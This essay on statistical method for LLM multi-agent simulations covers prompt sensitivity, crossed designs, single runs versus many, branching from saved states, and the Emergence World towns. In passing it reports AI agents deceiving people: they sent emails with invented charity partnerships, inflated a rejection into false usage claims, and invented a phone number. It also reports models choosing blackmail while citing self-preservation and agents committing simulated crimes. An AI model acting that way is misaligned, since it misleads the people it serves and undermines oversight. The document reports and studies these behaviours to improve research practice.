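| Change of format and opponent in Ye and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
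|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph to list, fixed opponents | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Paragraph to list, copy of itself | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Paragraph to table, fixed opponents | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Paragraph to table, copy of itself | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

When copies of a model played each other, the largest effect of format ranged from 7.7 points for DeepSeek to 77.7 for Claude. Switching to a list had a larger effect between copies than against fixed opponents for three of the families, and a smaller effect for DeepSeek. The effect may have been larger for those three because one agent's defection gives the other a reason to defect. But switching to a table had a much smaller effect between copies of GPT-5.2 or Claude than against fixed opponents, so interaction doesn't always make a model more sensitive to format.

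The games also differ in more than whether the opponent responds. When copies of a model play each other, both players receive the new format, and the prompt describes the opponent as another model with the same kind of prompt. In the other games, the prompt describes an opponent with a fixed, unknown policy. A model might cooperate more because it expects a similar player to choose as it does. The software also counted replies that were still unreadable after one retry as defections, so formatting errors could account for part of any difference.

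Other parts of the prompt mattered less. For GPT-5.2, changing how the prompt displayed past rounds moved cooperation by at most 6.2 percentage points, while describing the game in moral terms raised it by 19.3. Because no rate can exceed 100%, that increase means GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard description in that experiment, compared with 98.2% in the persona experiment. Both experiments used the paragraph persona but described the game in different words, which probably explains the gap.

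### An echo chamber of 100 agents

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network on which 100 agents discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion and saw only its neighbors' posts. It could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers presented each agent's profile as a list or as prose and measured how much the agents interacted with others who shared their opinion.

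One measure was stance assortativity, which is 0 if opinion has no influence on who interacts with whom and 1 if agents interact only with those who share their opinion. For GPT-5.2, it was 0.194 lower with prose profiles. By comparison, an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), found that rewiring the network so that more neighbors started with the same opinion raised assortativity from 0.142 to 0.287. The format of the profiles therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as who was connected to whom.

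Prose profiles had opposite effects in different models. They lowered the share of reposts and replies between agents with the same opinion by 5.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised it by 1.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Making agents active more often raised assortativity in all four models.

GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions under the two formats, but the same target in only 55.1%. The second figure is hard to interpret without a comparison between runs of the same model with identical prompts, because the model would also pick some different targets in those. The average differences over 30 pairs of runs don't have this weakness.

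Even so, the two papers report different results for GPT-5.2. The earlier one found that showing agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber and that making them active more often had no significant effect. The later one found the reverse, using what it describes as the same simulation settings. The difference could be due to chance, the choice of test, an unreported change in the settings or an update to the hosted model.

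### When the ranking depends on the wording

Two models can differ in opposite directions under two prompts. These are invented cooperation rates:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | 65% |

Suppose a laboratory runs each model 400 times with wording 1. If cooperation varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for A's lead is 27 to 33 points. A second laboratory does the same with wording 2 and finds that B leads by 27 to 33 points. Both results are correct, but each holds only for the wording used, so neither shows that one model is more cooperative in general.

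Statisticians call this a model-by-configuration interaction, because the difference between the models depends on the configuration. Here the difference changes by 60 points, from +30 to −30. Wording can have a strong effect without changing the models' ranking. If wording 2 lowered both models' rates by 50 points, A would still lead by 30.

Rewording a prompt reorders the ranking of real models in some studies and barely changes it in others. In BiAxisBias, each model's score moved by 5 to 14 points across five wordings, but one model came first every time and most ranks changed little. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), four models answered questions and another model judged their answers. On one task, 43.3% of rank positions changed between paraphrases of the judge's prompt. *MEMO* (2026) describes the rules of Kuhn poker, a simple card game, in five styles, including a gladiator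 theme and a spy mission. Changing the style reordered the models' ranking even though the rules and actions stayed the same.

### Crossing models with configurations

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every model runs in every configuration from a sample of reasonable ones. The outcome of a run then has four parts:

*Y* = *M* + *C* + *I* + *R*

*M* is the model's average over the whole range of configurations, and *C* is how much a configuration raises or lowers the outcome for all models. *I* is the extra effect of that configuration on that model, and *R* is chance. When the experimenter subtracts one model's result from another's in the same configuration, *C* cancels out. For *k* configurations with *n* runs of each model in each, the average difference has

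variance = 2*V* / *k* + 2σ² / (*kn*)

where *V* is the variance of *I* and σ² is the variance between runs. Only more configurations can shrink the first term. Suppose *I* has a standard deviation of 15 points and chance one of 20, and the experimenter can afford 100 runs of each model:

| Design | Standard error from chance alone | Standard error for the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 configuration, 100 runs | 2.8 | 21.4 |
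| 10 configurations, 10 runs each | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 20 configurations, 5 runs each | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 configurations, 2 runs each | 2.8 | 4.1 |

An experimenter who uses one configuration and the ordinary formula would report a standard error of 2.8 points, but the uncertainty about the whole range of configurations is 21.4 points, nearly eight times as large. Even a million runs would reduce it only to 21.2. If the design is balanced and the configurations are chosen at random, the experimenter can simply calculate one difference per configuration and treat those differences as the observations.

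*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of single models. In simulations, intervals that left out the variance from prompts and judges contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew. Messing treats an agent's surrounding software as part of the prompt, so differences between memory systems or tools would count as prompt variance.

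One model can cooperate more than another on average but less in some configurations, so a study should also report how often the ordering holds. If model A cooperates more than model B in 17 of 20 configurations, it leads in an estimated 85% of configurations, with a 95% interval of 62% to 97%. With five runs per configuration, a true lead of 5 points would appear reversed about a third of the time. Some of the three exceptions could therefore be due to chance, and repeating those configurations would help check this.

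Many settings make little difference, so a pilot can show which ones deserve the most attention. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, simulated an epidemic among 100 agents that decided each day whether to stay at home. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" made no significant difference, and neither did changing the agents' names. Replacing "knows" with "learns" did make a difference, as did telling the agents they had savings. But the study used only five runs per version and compared daily figures, which depend on one another within a run. The significant results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and five runs can't rule out a moderate effect from swapping synonyms.

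*Bias Cascade* (2026) found that whether simulations reproduced known social effects depended on the model and the wording, but not significantly on population size. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Researchers may need to test memory designs separately for each model. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) found that agents driven by a small Qwen model changed opinions erratically with one memory design but were stable with a simpler one.

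### TRAILS and the audit card

To help researchers decide what to vary, Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a "Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations". It separates changes to the simulated system from changes to how the prompt presents it:

| What changes | Dimensions in TRAILS |
|---|---|
| The agents | Model and its settings; persona and goals; beliefs and reasoning; memory |
| Their interaction | Who can act, when and how; interventions such as moderation |
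| The whole system | Network, institutions and other surroundings; size and makeup of the population |
| Presentation only | Format; order and placement of instructions; wording and labels; display of past events; order of presentation |

An accompanying audit card has five steps:

1. State the claim, what it is for, and what would have to stay the same for it to survive, such as the direction of an effect.
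2. List the changes to test, and decide whether each is relevant to the claim or merely a detail of implementation.
3. Before seeing results, fix the alternatives, models, number of runs and tolerance.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Limit the claim to what survived.

The card has four possible verdicts. A claim is robust if it holds under all the changes with enough data, and scope-limited if it holds under only some of the relevant conditions. It is implementation-sensitive if a supposedly irrelevant detail substantially changes the conclusion, and inconclusive if the evidence is insufficient. The claim that GPT-5.2's agents cooperate stably was implementation-sensitive because the conclusion depended on the persona's format. The claim that an echo chamber forms was inconclusive because the researchers had not defined how much clustering counts as an echo chamber.

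The conclusion depends heavily on how researchers classify each setting in the second step. Ye and colleagues treat the number of posts shown to agents as irrelevant to the echo-chamber claim, but social networks differ in how much they show their users. Someone who considered the number relevant would take a large effect as a reason to narrow the claim rather than as a fault in the implementation. If researchers publish their reasons for each classification, readers can reach a different conclusion from the same results.

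The framework also has a gap, because the researchers changed one setting at a time and didn't run most of the 36 combinations of their three persona formats, three descriptions of the game and four displays of past rounds. The list might have much less effect, for example, when the prompt describes the game in moral terms. A crossed design can include such combinations by drawing them at random.

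### Naming the range of a claim

The space of possible configurations is endless, but a study needs only a sample of it. As in an opinion poll, precision depends mainly on how many configurations the experimenter samples, not on how many exist. The experimenter needs to define the range to sample from and state it in the claim, as in "With copies of itself as partners, A cooperated more than B in 17 of 20 configurations drawn from these 36." A configuration outside that range might give a different result.

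The experimenter should fix the range before seeing results, because the choice of range can favor one model. Messing cites research on text labeling in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects. Audits are also costly, so Ye and colleagues' earlier paper matches the amount of checking to the claim. A study that only suggests a hypothesis needs a few checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most.

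Another objection is that a deployed system has only one configuration. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) distinguishes between comparing models, which should be done with the surrounding software fixed or matched, and comparing complete systems, where each can keep its own software. A company choosing between two finished systems should run exactly those two, many times. It doesn't need to know how they would rank with other prompts, but its results will apply only to the systems, not to their underlying models.

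Even a finished system rarely stays in one configuration for long, because its developers revise the prompt, the hosted model may change, and customers use it for new purposes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a Llama model ranked countries on various traits. Rewording the prompt significantly changed 8.9% of the ranks tested, while changing the deployment context significantly changed 35.6%.

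### Behavior that depends on the other agents

The other agents are also part of the configuration, so a tendency seen in a simulation may not belong to the model alone. Suppose one model always cooperates and another plays tit for tat. If each plays only with copies of itself, both cooperate in every round, and they can't be distinguished however many times the simulation is run. In ten rounds against an agent that always defects, the first cooperates ten times and the second once. In this example, the second model's rule for responding belongs to the model, but its cooperation rate also depends on the other agents.

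The ranking of real models can reverse in this way. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a game. When two aggressive strategies met, the cooperation rate was 0% for Claude 4.6 and 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an aggressive strategy met a cooperative one, the rate was 30% for Claude and 9% for Gemini.

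*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with different partners and different levels of risk. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player can add zero, two or four units to a common pool. If the pool is below 120 units at the end, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share whenever there was any risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, which could only lower their own payoff. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced contributions at zero risk in most of them.

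The models' behavior was therefore fairly stable under a fixed prompt, but their success depended on their partners. Six players who each contribute 2 per round reach the target of 120 exactly. If one contributes nothing in the last round, the pool ends at 118 and the group misses the target. Huynh and colleagues found that one such partner often caused a group of exact contributors to fail, while a group that contributed more than needed could still succeed. A researcher who recorded only whether groups succeeded might wrongly blame the failure on the exact contributors' model.

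Some tendencies persist when the prompt is reworded. *Read and Ignore* (2026) let agents choose what to do in public-service scenarios such as healthcare and education. Under every rewording, one small Llama model kept producing material without stopping, and a small Qwen model mostly reread its files. But the share of Llama's runs that produced anything ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the wording. A report can therefore attribute each type of behavior to its model over the prompts tested, but it needs to state the prompt alongside any single rate.

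A model's behavior can also depend on its partners, so a claim that goes beyond one simulated town of mixed models needs evidence from several populations. Huynh and colleagues tested every pair of models in groups of six, in every proportion from one against five to five against one. They then used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least had the advantage. In a larger, randomly mixed population, a model that contributed exactly its fair share had the advantage at moderate and high risk.

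## What a single run can establish

A single run can prove that something is possible, and so refute a claim that it never happens. It can also show how an outcome came about and reveal faults in the setup. It can't show how often something happens, what usually happens, or which of two models is better.

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit AI Digest, provides examples of all of these. Its agents run on models from different companies, and each has a computer with internet access. They share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. The village opened in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. It had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day when Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), AI Digest's cofounder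 Adam Binksmith compares the village to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study.

### One village, one history

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the village's events as "existence proofs". For example, after the organizers closed the chat to humans, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, which shows that such agents can recruit people without human help in the chat. The agents had earlier raised about $2,000 for charity, but humans were still chatting with them then, so this shows only that agents can raise money with human participation.

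A single run can disprove a claim that something never happens. In 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Nobody had told them to do this, so it is false that agents mislead outsiders only when a person tells them to. But a single run without false claims can't show that a model never makes them, because that result is compatible with a model that makes them in up to 95% of runs.

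A single run can also be strong evidence against a claim that an outcome almost never happens. If a developer claims that a town collapses in at most 1% of runs and the town collapses in the next run, either the claim is wrong or something with at most a 1% chance has happened. But the run is strong evidence only if the experimenter picked it before seeing how it ended.

Close reading can uncover mechanisms that nobody thought to measure. Kozobarich describes how the agents offered a benefits calculator to the charity Heifer International and received a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of interest and repeated this in later emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. In another case, Gemini 3.1 made a note to avoid some discussion threads because the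 agents there were only talking in circles. When it later condensed its memory, it turned this note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". The researchers found this by comparing the memory file with its earlier version.

The record can also reveal a faulty test. In the village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves. Repeating the tournament without fixing this fault would have made the results more precise, but they still wouldn't have measured how well the agents themselves play chess.

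The village's history can't show what is typical of a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced it was trapped, when it was misclicking. It had recorded repeated errors in its memory and came to expect more. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same pattern. The village can't show this because it has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories.

Rankings have the same problem. In 2026 a newer group of agents raised only $510 for charity, about a quarter of the 2025 total. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) rejects the conclusion that newer models are worse at fundraising, because humans could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Tekofsky less cautiously reports that Claude agents led on nearly every goal in 2025. Success on many goals is better evidence than success on one, but the village's 16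 goals were not independent contests, because the agents kept their memories from goal to goal and influenced one another throughout.

### The case for a few long runs

Some researchers choose to study a few long runs in depth. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for testing agents on long, messy, real-world tasks and having people read the records closely. They intend these "open-world evaluations" to complement benchmarks.

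One reason to run small studies is that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train a model on, so a high score may not carry over to other tasks. An agent can also fail a benchmark task because of an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, which a person running a small study can remove so that the agent can continue. Another reason is cost. One experiment, in which agents built a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), cost about $20,000, so nobody is likely to repeat it hundreds of times.

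Kapoor and colleagues mainly want to learn what agents can do under favorable conditions before those abilities become common. In their first test, an agent driven by Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish a simple iPhone app. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because the agent itself failed, when it couldn't find login details it already had. The researchers warned Apple that agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

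The record of the run showed behavior that could not be seen from the outcome alone. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. It also cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour without being told to.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend six safeguards: state what the run measures, document every human intervention, publish the logs, monitor the agent live, rehearse beforehand, and report the cost. They accept that such tests can't cleanly rank models, because the variation between runs may be larger than the difference between agents, and that we can learn little about a typical attempt from one success. For the app, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. That is enough evidence to justify warning Apple, but a business that wants to rely on the agent would need more.

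The claim that "large samples are needed only for average performance" is too strong, however, because finding the best that an agent can do also takes many runs if success is rare. One success proves that the agent can do a task, but an agent that succeeds in 10% of runs will fail a single run nine times out of ten, so one failure doesn't prove that it can't. A single run is just as likely to miss an equally rare disaster. Human help reduces this problem only when the failures come from obstacles that a person can remove.

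This matters for the same group's second study, which reported failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and clearly rejected both. According to a MINT Lab news digest, the study had five runs. Even if all five failed, that alone would be consistent with a success rate of up to 45%.

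The logs make bad luck a less likely explanation. In both main runs, the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, left more than half of their model budget unspent and answered criticism by adding caveats. A different model with different software repeated nearly all of these faults on one of the papers. This is good evidence of how these agents fail at this kind of work, though two papers are a small sample of research questions.

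The researchers also recorded predictions before the runs, which made it harder for them to claim afterwards that they had expected the result. According to MINT Lab, nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but they were wrong.

### Why a story doesn't establish a cause

Someone reading the record of a single run closely can easily mistake the order of events for cause and effect. Suppose the storekeeper in the invented town refuses to share food on day 8, and everyone is dead on day 9. If the store had been nearly empty since day 3, sharing would have changed nothing, yet the refusal would still look decisive. The record includes only the history with the refusal, so the reader can't compare it with one in which the storekeeper shared.

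Counting events across many records doesn't solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from a safety test in which agents encountered malicious instructions. The data showed no clear difference in danger between online services and local files, even though about 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed instructions that had arrived through a service. The benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the classified tasks, so a similar share of unsafe actions would be expected even if both routes were equally dangerous.

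An agent's own explanation can mislead too. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined scenarios in which models sometimes chose blackmail and mentioned self-preservation in their reasoning. When the researchers removed such statements and had the models continue from that point many times, the chance of blackmail hardly changed. They concluded that the statements were more rationalizations than causes. Someone who read the record of only one run could easily have concluded that fear of shutdown drove the decision.

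### Restarting a run from a saved state

Branching supplies the missing comparison. To test whether the storekeeper's refusal mattered, an experimenter would:

1. Save the complete state of the town just before the refusal.
2. Restart it without changes and check that the restored town behaves like the original.
3. Restart it 20 times with the refusal and 20 times with the storekeeper sharing, using new random numbers each time.
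4. Compare how many towns collapse in each group.

Suppose 18 of 20 towns collapse with the refusal and 17 of 20 collapse without it. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to +25. The refusal may have made collapse somewhat more likely, but the town would probably have collapsed without it.

*WhatIf* (2026), a program for exploring policy simulations, saves every agent's position, messages and prompt history after each round and can start a new branch from any saved round. Zhang and colleagues, whose economic simulations appeared earlier, define an intervention as a step at which the history forks and a change to the world at that step. The change takes effect before any agent observes the new step, and every agent resumes with the memories it had at that point in the original run.

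Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish between editing what agents remember and editing what happened. If an experimenter deletes all memory of a theft but leaves the food missing, the agents face a shortage with no memory of its cause. This tests the effect of knowing about the theft, given that the food is gone. To test the effect of the theft itself, the experimenter must branch the run before the theft happens.

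Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, branched a 20-round discussion in which five agents debated three ways to provide universal health coverage. They used a small model with greedy decoding on a system that could replay the discussion exactly. Where two tokens had nearly equal scores, they slightly altered the model's internal numbers, which sometimes changed the text.

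They then followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, but a preference or decision changed in only four, and the final decision in three. All 16 restarts without an alteration reproduced the original discussion. So a changed word can alter a group's decision, though often it changes only the conversation. Because the researchers selected which branches to follow, 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how often the decision changes, and they claim only that it can.

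All continuations from one saved state share the same past. Forty of them can show whether the refusal mattered in that town, but not whether refusals usually matter. Testing the general claim would require saved states from several independent runs.

### When the outcome was settled

An experimenter can find out when an outcome became likely by branching from successive days of a run. Suppose a run of the invented town ended in collapse. The experimenter restarts it ten times from the end of day 1 and ten times from the end of day 3. Three of the day 1 continuations collapse, and nine of the day 3 continuations do. The overall collapse rate is 30%, so the town was apparently at no unusual risk after day 1, but collapse had become very likely by the end of day 3.

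Ten continuations give only rough estimates. The 95% intervals for the risk of collapse are 7% to 65% for day 1 and 55% to nearly 100% for day 3. A permutation test on the difference gives a p-value of 0.02, so the risk probably did rise. Ten continuations from the end of day 2 would help narrow down when it rose. If several important things happened on the same day, the experimenter would still have to branch on each one to find out which mattered. The original run shouldn't count as an eleventh continuation, since the experimenter chose it because it collapsed.

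The law of total variance describes the same idea across all runs. Let *Y* be 1 if a town collapses and 0 if it survives, and let *S*ₜ be its complete state at the end of day *t*. Then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*ₜ)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*ₜ])

E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the variance that remains after day *t*, averaged over all the states that runs may have reached. The second is the variance, as of day *t*, in the towns' chances of collapse. If all towns start from the same state, the first term initially contains all the variance. By the last day, the second contains all of it. Variance moves only from the first term to the second, provided *S*ₜ includes everything that can affect the future.

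Suppose that by the end of day 3, a quarter of towns have a 90% chance of collapse and the rest have a 10% chance. The overall rate is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. In both groups, the remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the first term is 0.09. The two groups differ from the overall rate by 0.6 and 0.2, so the second term is

0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12

The total is 0.21, which equals 0.3 × 0.7, the variance in outcomes when 30% of runs collapse. Events in the first three days therefore account for 0.12 / 0.21, or 57%, of the variance.

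Branching from one run estimates the chance of collapse only for that run's states. Estimating the overall collapse rate of 57% this way takes saved states from many runs, with several continuations of each. The 20 continuations from days 1 and 3 alone would take up to 560 simulated days, nearly as many as 19 complete runs, so making new runs is a better way to estimate the overall rate.

### Checking that a restored run is the same run

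Branching works only if the restored state matches the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this can fail without anyone noticing. They tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which an agent's tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script took the agent's place, so no language model added variation. They then counted how many restored runs diverged from the original:

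| Method of restoring the state | Diverged at 5% failure rate | Diverged at 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Load a saved copy and set the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Replay all recorded actions from the start | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Load a saved copy that includes the random-number position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved copies matched the original state byte for byte, but they did not include the random number generator's position in its sequence. After a restart, the program therefore drew different numbers than it would have without the restart, and different tool calls failed. Replaying the recorded actions drew the same numbers as before, which restored the generator's position.

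Comparing the restored copies would not have revealed the error, because five copies of each state agreed with each other even when they differed from the original run. The final scores would not have revealed it either, because the script repeated failed calls until they succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that restoration can go wrong without being noticed, but not how often this would change a conclusion about AI agents. The effect could be much larger in a town where an agent loses its only meal when a call fails.

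A branching study should therefore restore a run without editing it, compare it with the original or with a state rebuilt by replaying the record, and publish how often the two agree. The saved state must include the positions of all random-number generators and anything else the program keeps in memory. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the program silently ignored restored database files because it was still using older copies in memory.

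Once the check has passed, each continuation needs new scheduling and generation seeds. If they reuse the old seeds, ten continuations may all be identical, as the five restored copies were.

Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with the same seed through an outside provider, none of four comparable replies matched, while all 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. Without exact replay, the experimenter must continue both the restored and original runs repeatedly to show that their outcomes have similar distributions. *RippleCP* (2026), which measures when coding agents benefit from saving their work, could not control the model's seed, so the difference between two matched branches could change sign from one attempt to the next. Its protocol repeats the unstable comparisons and keeps every result, including contradictory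 ones.

### The run that gets reported

Researchers often make several runs but describe only one in detail, and the most striking run makes the best story. If a town has a 30% chance of collapsing in each run, there is an 83% chance that it collapses in at least one of five runs. A writer who always describes the most dramatic of the five will therefore usually describe a collapse, even though the town survives in most runs.

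The same selection can happen between research groups. If only the laboratories that see a collapse publish, readers will find no reports of survival. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 is accepted is 64%.

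Selection also happens within a run. AI Village's researchers reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, or about one per 1,700 summaries. Any of the 64 would make a memorable example, but a reader would need both counts to tell how rare such cases were.

A run that researchers selected from many can still show that an outcome such as collapse is possible, even if it happened only once in a thousand runs, but they can't treat that run as typical. They should therefore report how many runs they made, including rehearsals and abandoned attempts, and how they chose the one they describe.

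In *Emergence World*, a single run stands for a whole configuration in each of the five towns. Researchers can justify calling such a run "representative" only if they compared it with other runs of the same configuration. They could fix a rule in advance, such as choosing the run closest to the median on the main outcome. If the runs fall into distinct groups, they need one such run from each group. Choosing a run at random also avoids favoring one that makes a good story, but that run may be unusual.

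A run that is typical in one respect may be unusual in others. If a study measures five unrelated outcomes, only about 3% of runs fall in the middle half of the distribution on all five. A run's label should therefore name the outcome for which the run is typical, as in "Run 7 of 20, the closest to the median number of thefts; six of the 20 towns collapsed." If researchers made only one run, they should call it "the only run".

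## Emergence World: five AI towns compared

In spring 2026, the startup Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. A different model drove all ten agents in each of four towns, and the fifth town mixed the four models. Everyone survived in two towns, everyone died in two others, and three agents survived in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues, who ran the study, say these outcomes are not a ranking of the models, although much of the press treated them as one. The detailed results they publish come from a single run of each town.

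### How the towns worked

Each town had more than 40 locations, and its agents had more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in particular places. The agents had the same names and roles in every town, such as Kade the risk researcher and Lovely the community anchor. Time passed at normal speed, and the towns had live news, internet access and New York's weather.

Each agent constantly lost energy and died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. It could also steal everything another agent had, up to ten credits per theft, so repeated thefts could leave agents unable to recharge. The agents could also change the constitution or permanently remove an agent if 70% agreed.

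The prompt called violence criminal and theft illegal, but it also listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore "influence", one of four needs each agent had to maintain. Agents in every town received these conflicting instructions.

In the company's blog post, Akkil and colleagues give these crime totals:

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
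| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor, and added 32 articles to the constitution. GPT-5-mini's agents never voted and did too little to stay alive. The two violent towns, Grok's and Gemini's, had different mixes of crime. *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, an article in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, breaks Grok's total down into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. For Gemini, the business news site Verdict reports 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons, which leaves 65 other crimes, presumably thefts. Theft therefore made up 39% of the crimes in Grok's town, which died out, and perhaps 10% in Gemini's, which survived. Testing whether theft killed Grok's agents would require branching from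 a saved state, with and without the early thefts.

### The researchers' claims and the press reports

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times" and that the numbers varied but each town's qualitative behavior was consistent. They show one "representative run" per town without explaining how they chose it. In their limitations section, they make "no statistical claims about model rankings" and describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims about the models.

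Akkil and colleagues don't always keep to this. In defining the crime measure, they write that a high count under identical rules shows a tendency "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". One high count can't show that, because it could also be due to chance. In the company's post, they also disclaim causal claims, yet they suggest, based on the Gemini town, that highly creative and adaptable agents may be "structurally predisposed to behavioral instability".

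The coverage mostly omitted the caveats. In the *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) describes five simulations but mentions neither the repeated runs nor the warning against causal claims. The headline calls Claude "the safest". The article's figures are mostly accurate, but a reader would naturally take each one as a fact about a model.

The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry titled *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation*. The entry says both Claude and Gemini "maintained order", although Gemini's town had more crimes than any other. It also classifies the simulation as an incident with physical harm in the real estate industry. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it doesn't represent the organization's official views.

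Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct traits. This explanation doesn't fit the Grok town, where agents threw the first punches within hours of the start and five had committed violations by the end of the first day.

### What consistent repeats would show

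If the sentence about repeated runs is accurate, it's stronger evidence than anything else in the study. Suppose each of the four models had three runs, and the twelve outcomes fell into four distinct kinds, one for each model. The reasoning of a permutation test then applies. There are

12! / (3!)⁴ = 369,600

ways to assign the four model labels to the twelve runs, and only 4! = 24 of them sort the outcomes perfectly by model. If the choice of model made no difference, such a perfect sorting would happen about once in 15,400 times. Even with two runs per model, it would happen only 24 times in 2,520, or about 1% of the time.

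The weak point in this argument is how the outcomes were classified. Akkil and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, and the labels fit loosely. All ten agents in the GPT-5-mini town died, yet they describe it as "dysfunction", which their criteria reserve for towns whose population is intact. The criteria define a collapse as fewer than half of the agents still operating, which would make both the GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town collapses. If the researchers judged the repeats this loosely, they could have called quite different endings "consistent".

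Survival is harder to argue about. Suppose everyone lived in all three Claude runs and all three Gemini runs, and everyone died in all the others. Of the 369,600 arrangements, 2,400 would put each model's runs entirely among the survivors or entirely among the dead, which is 1 in 154. So the claim that these models behave differently in this configuration may be well supported, even on the crudest measure. (The paper doesn't state how many agents survived in the other runs.)

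How reliably a model's town ends one way is a separate matter. The one-sided 95% bound for an event that never occurred also works in reverse, for an outcome that occurred every time:

| Runs, all with the same outcome | The true rate of that outcome is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |

Three runs that all ended well are consistent with Claude's towns nearly always surviving, but also with them failing more than half the time. Ten runs that all ended well would rule out a failure rate that high, but would still allow one town in four to fail.

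The number of runs behind "several" has not been published. The paper dates all five published runs from March 29 to mid-April, so all the models had the same fortnight's news. If the repeats also ran in that fortnight, their agreement is weaker evidence of what would happen in other months.

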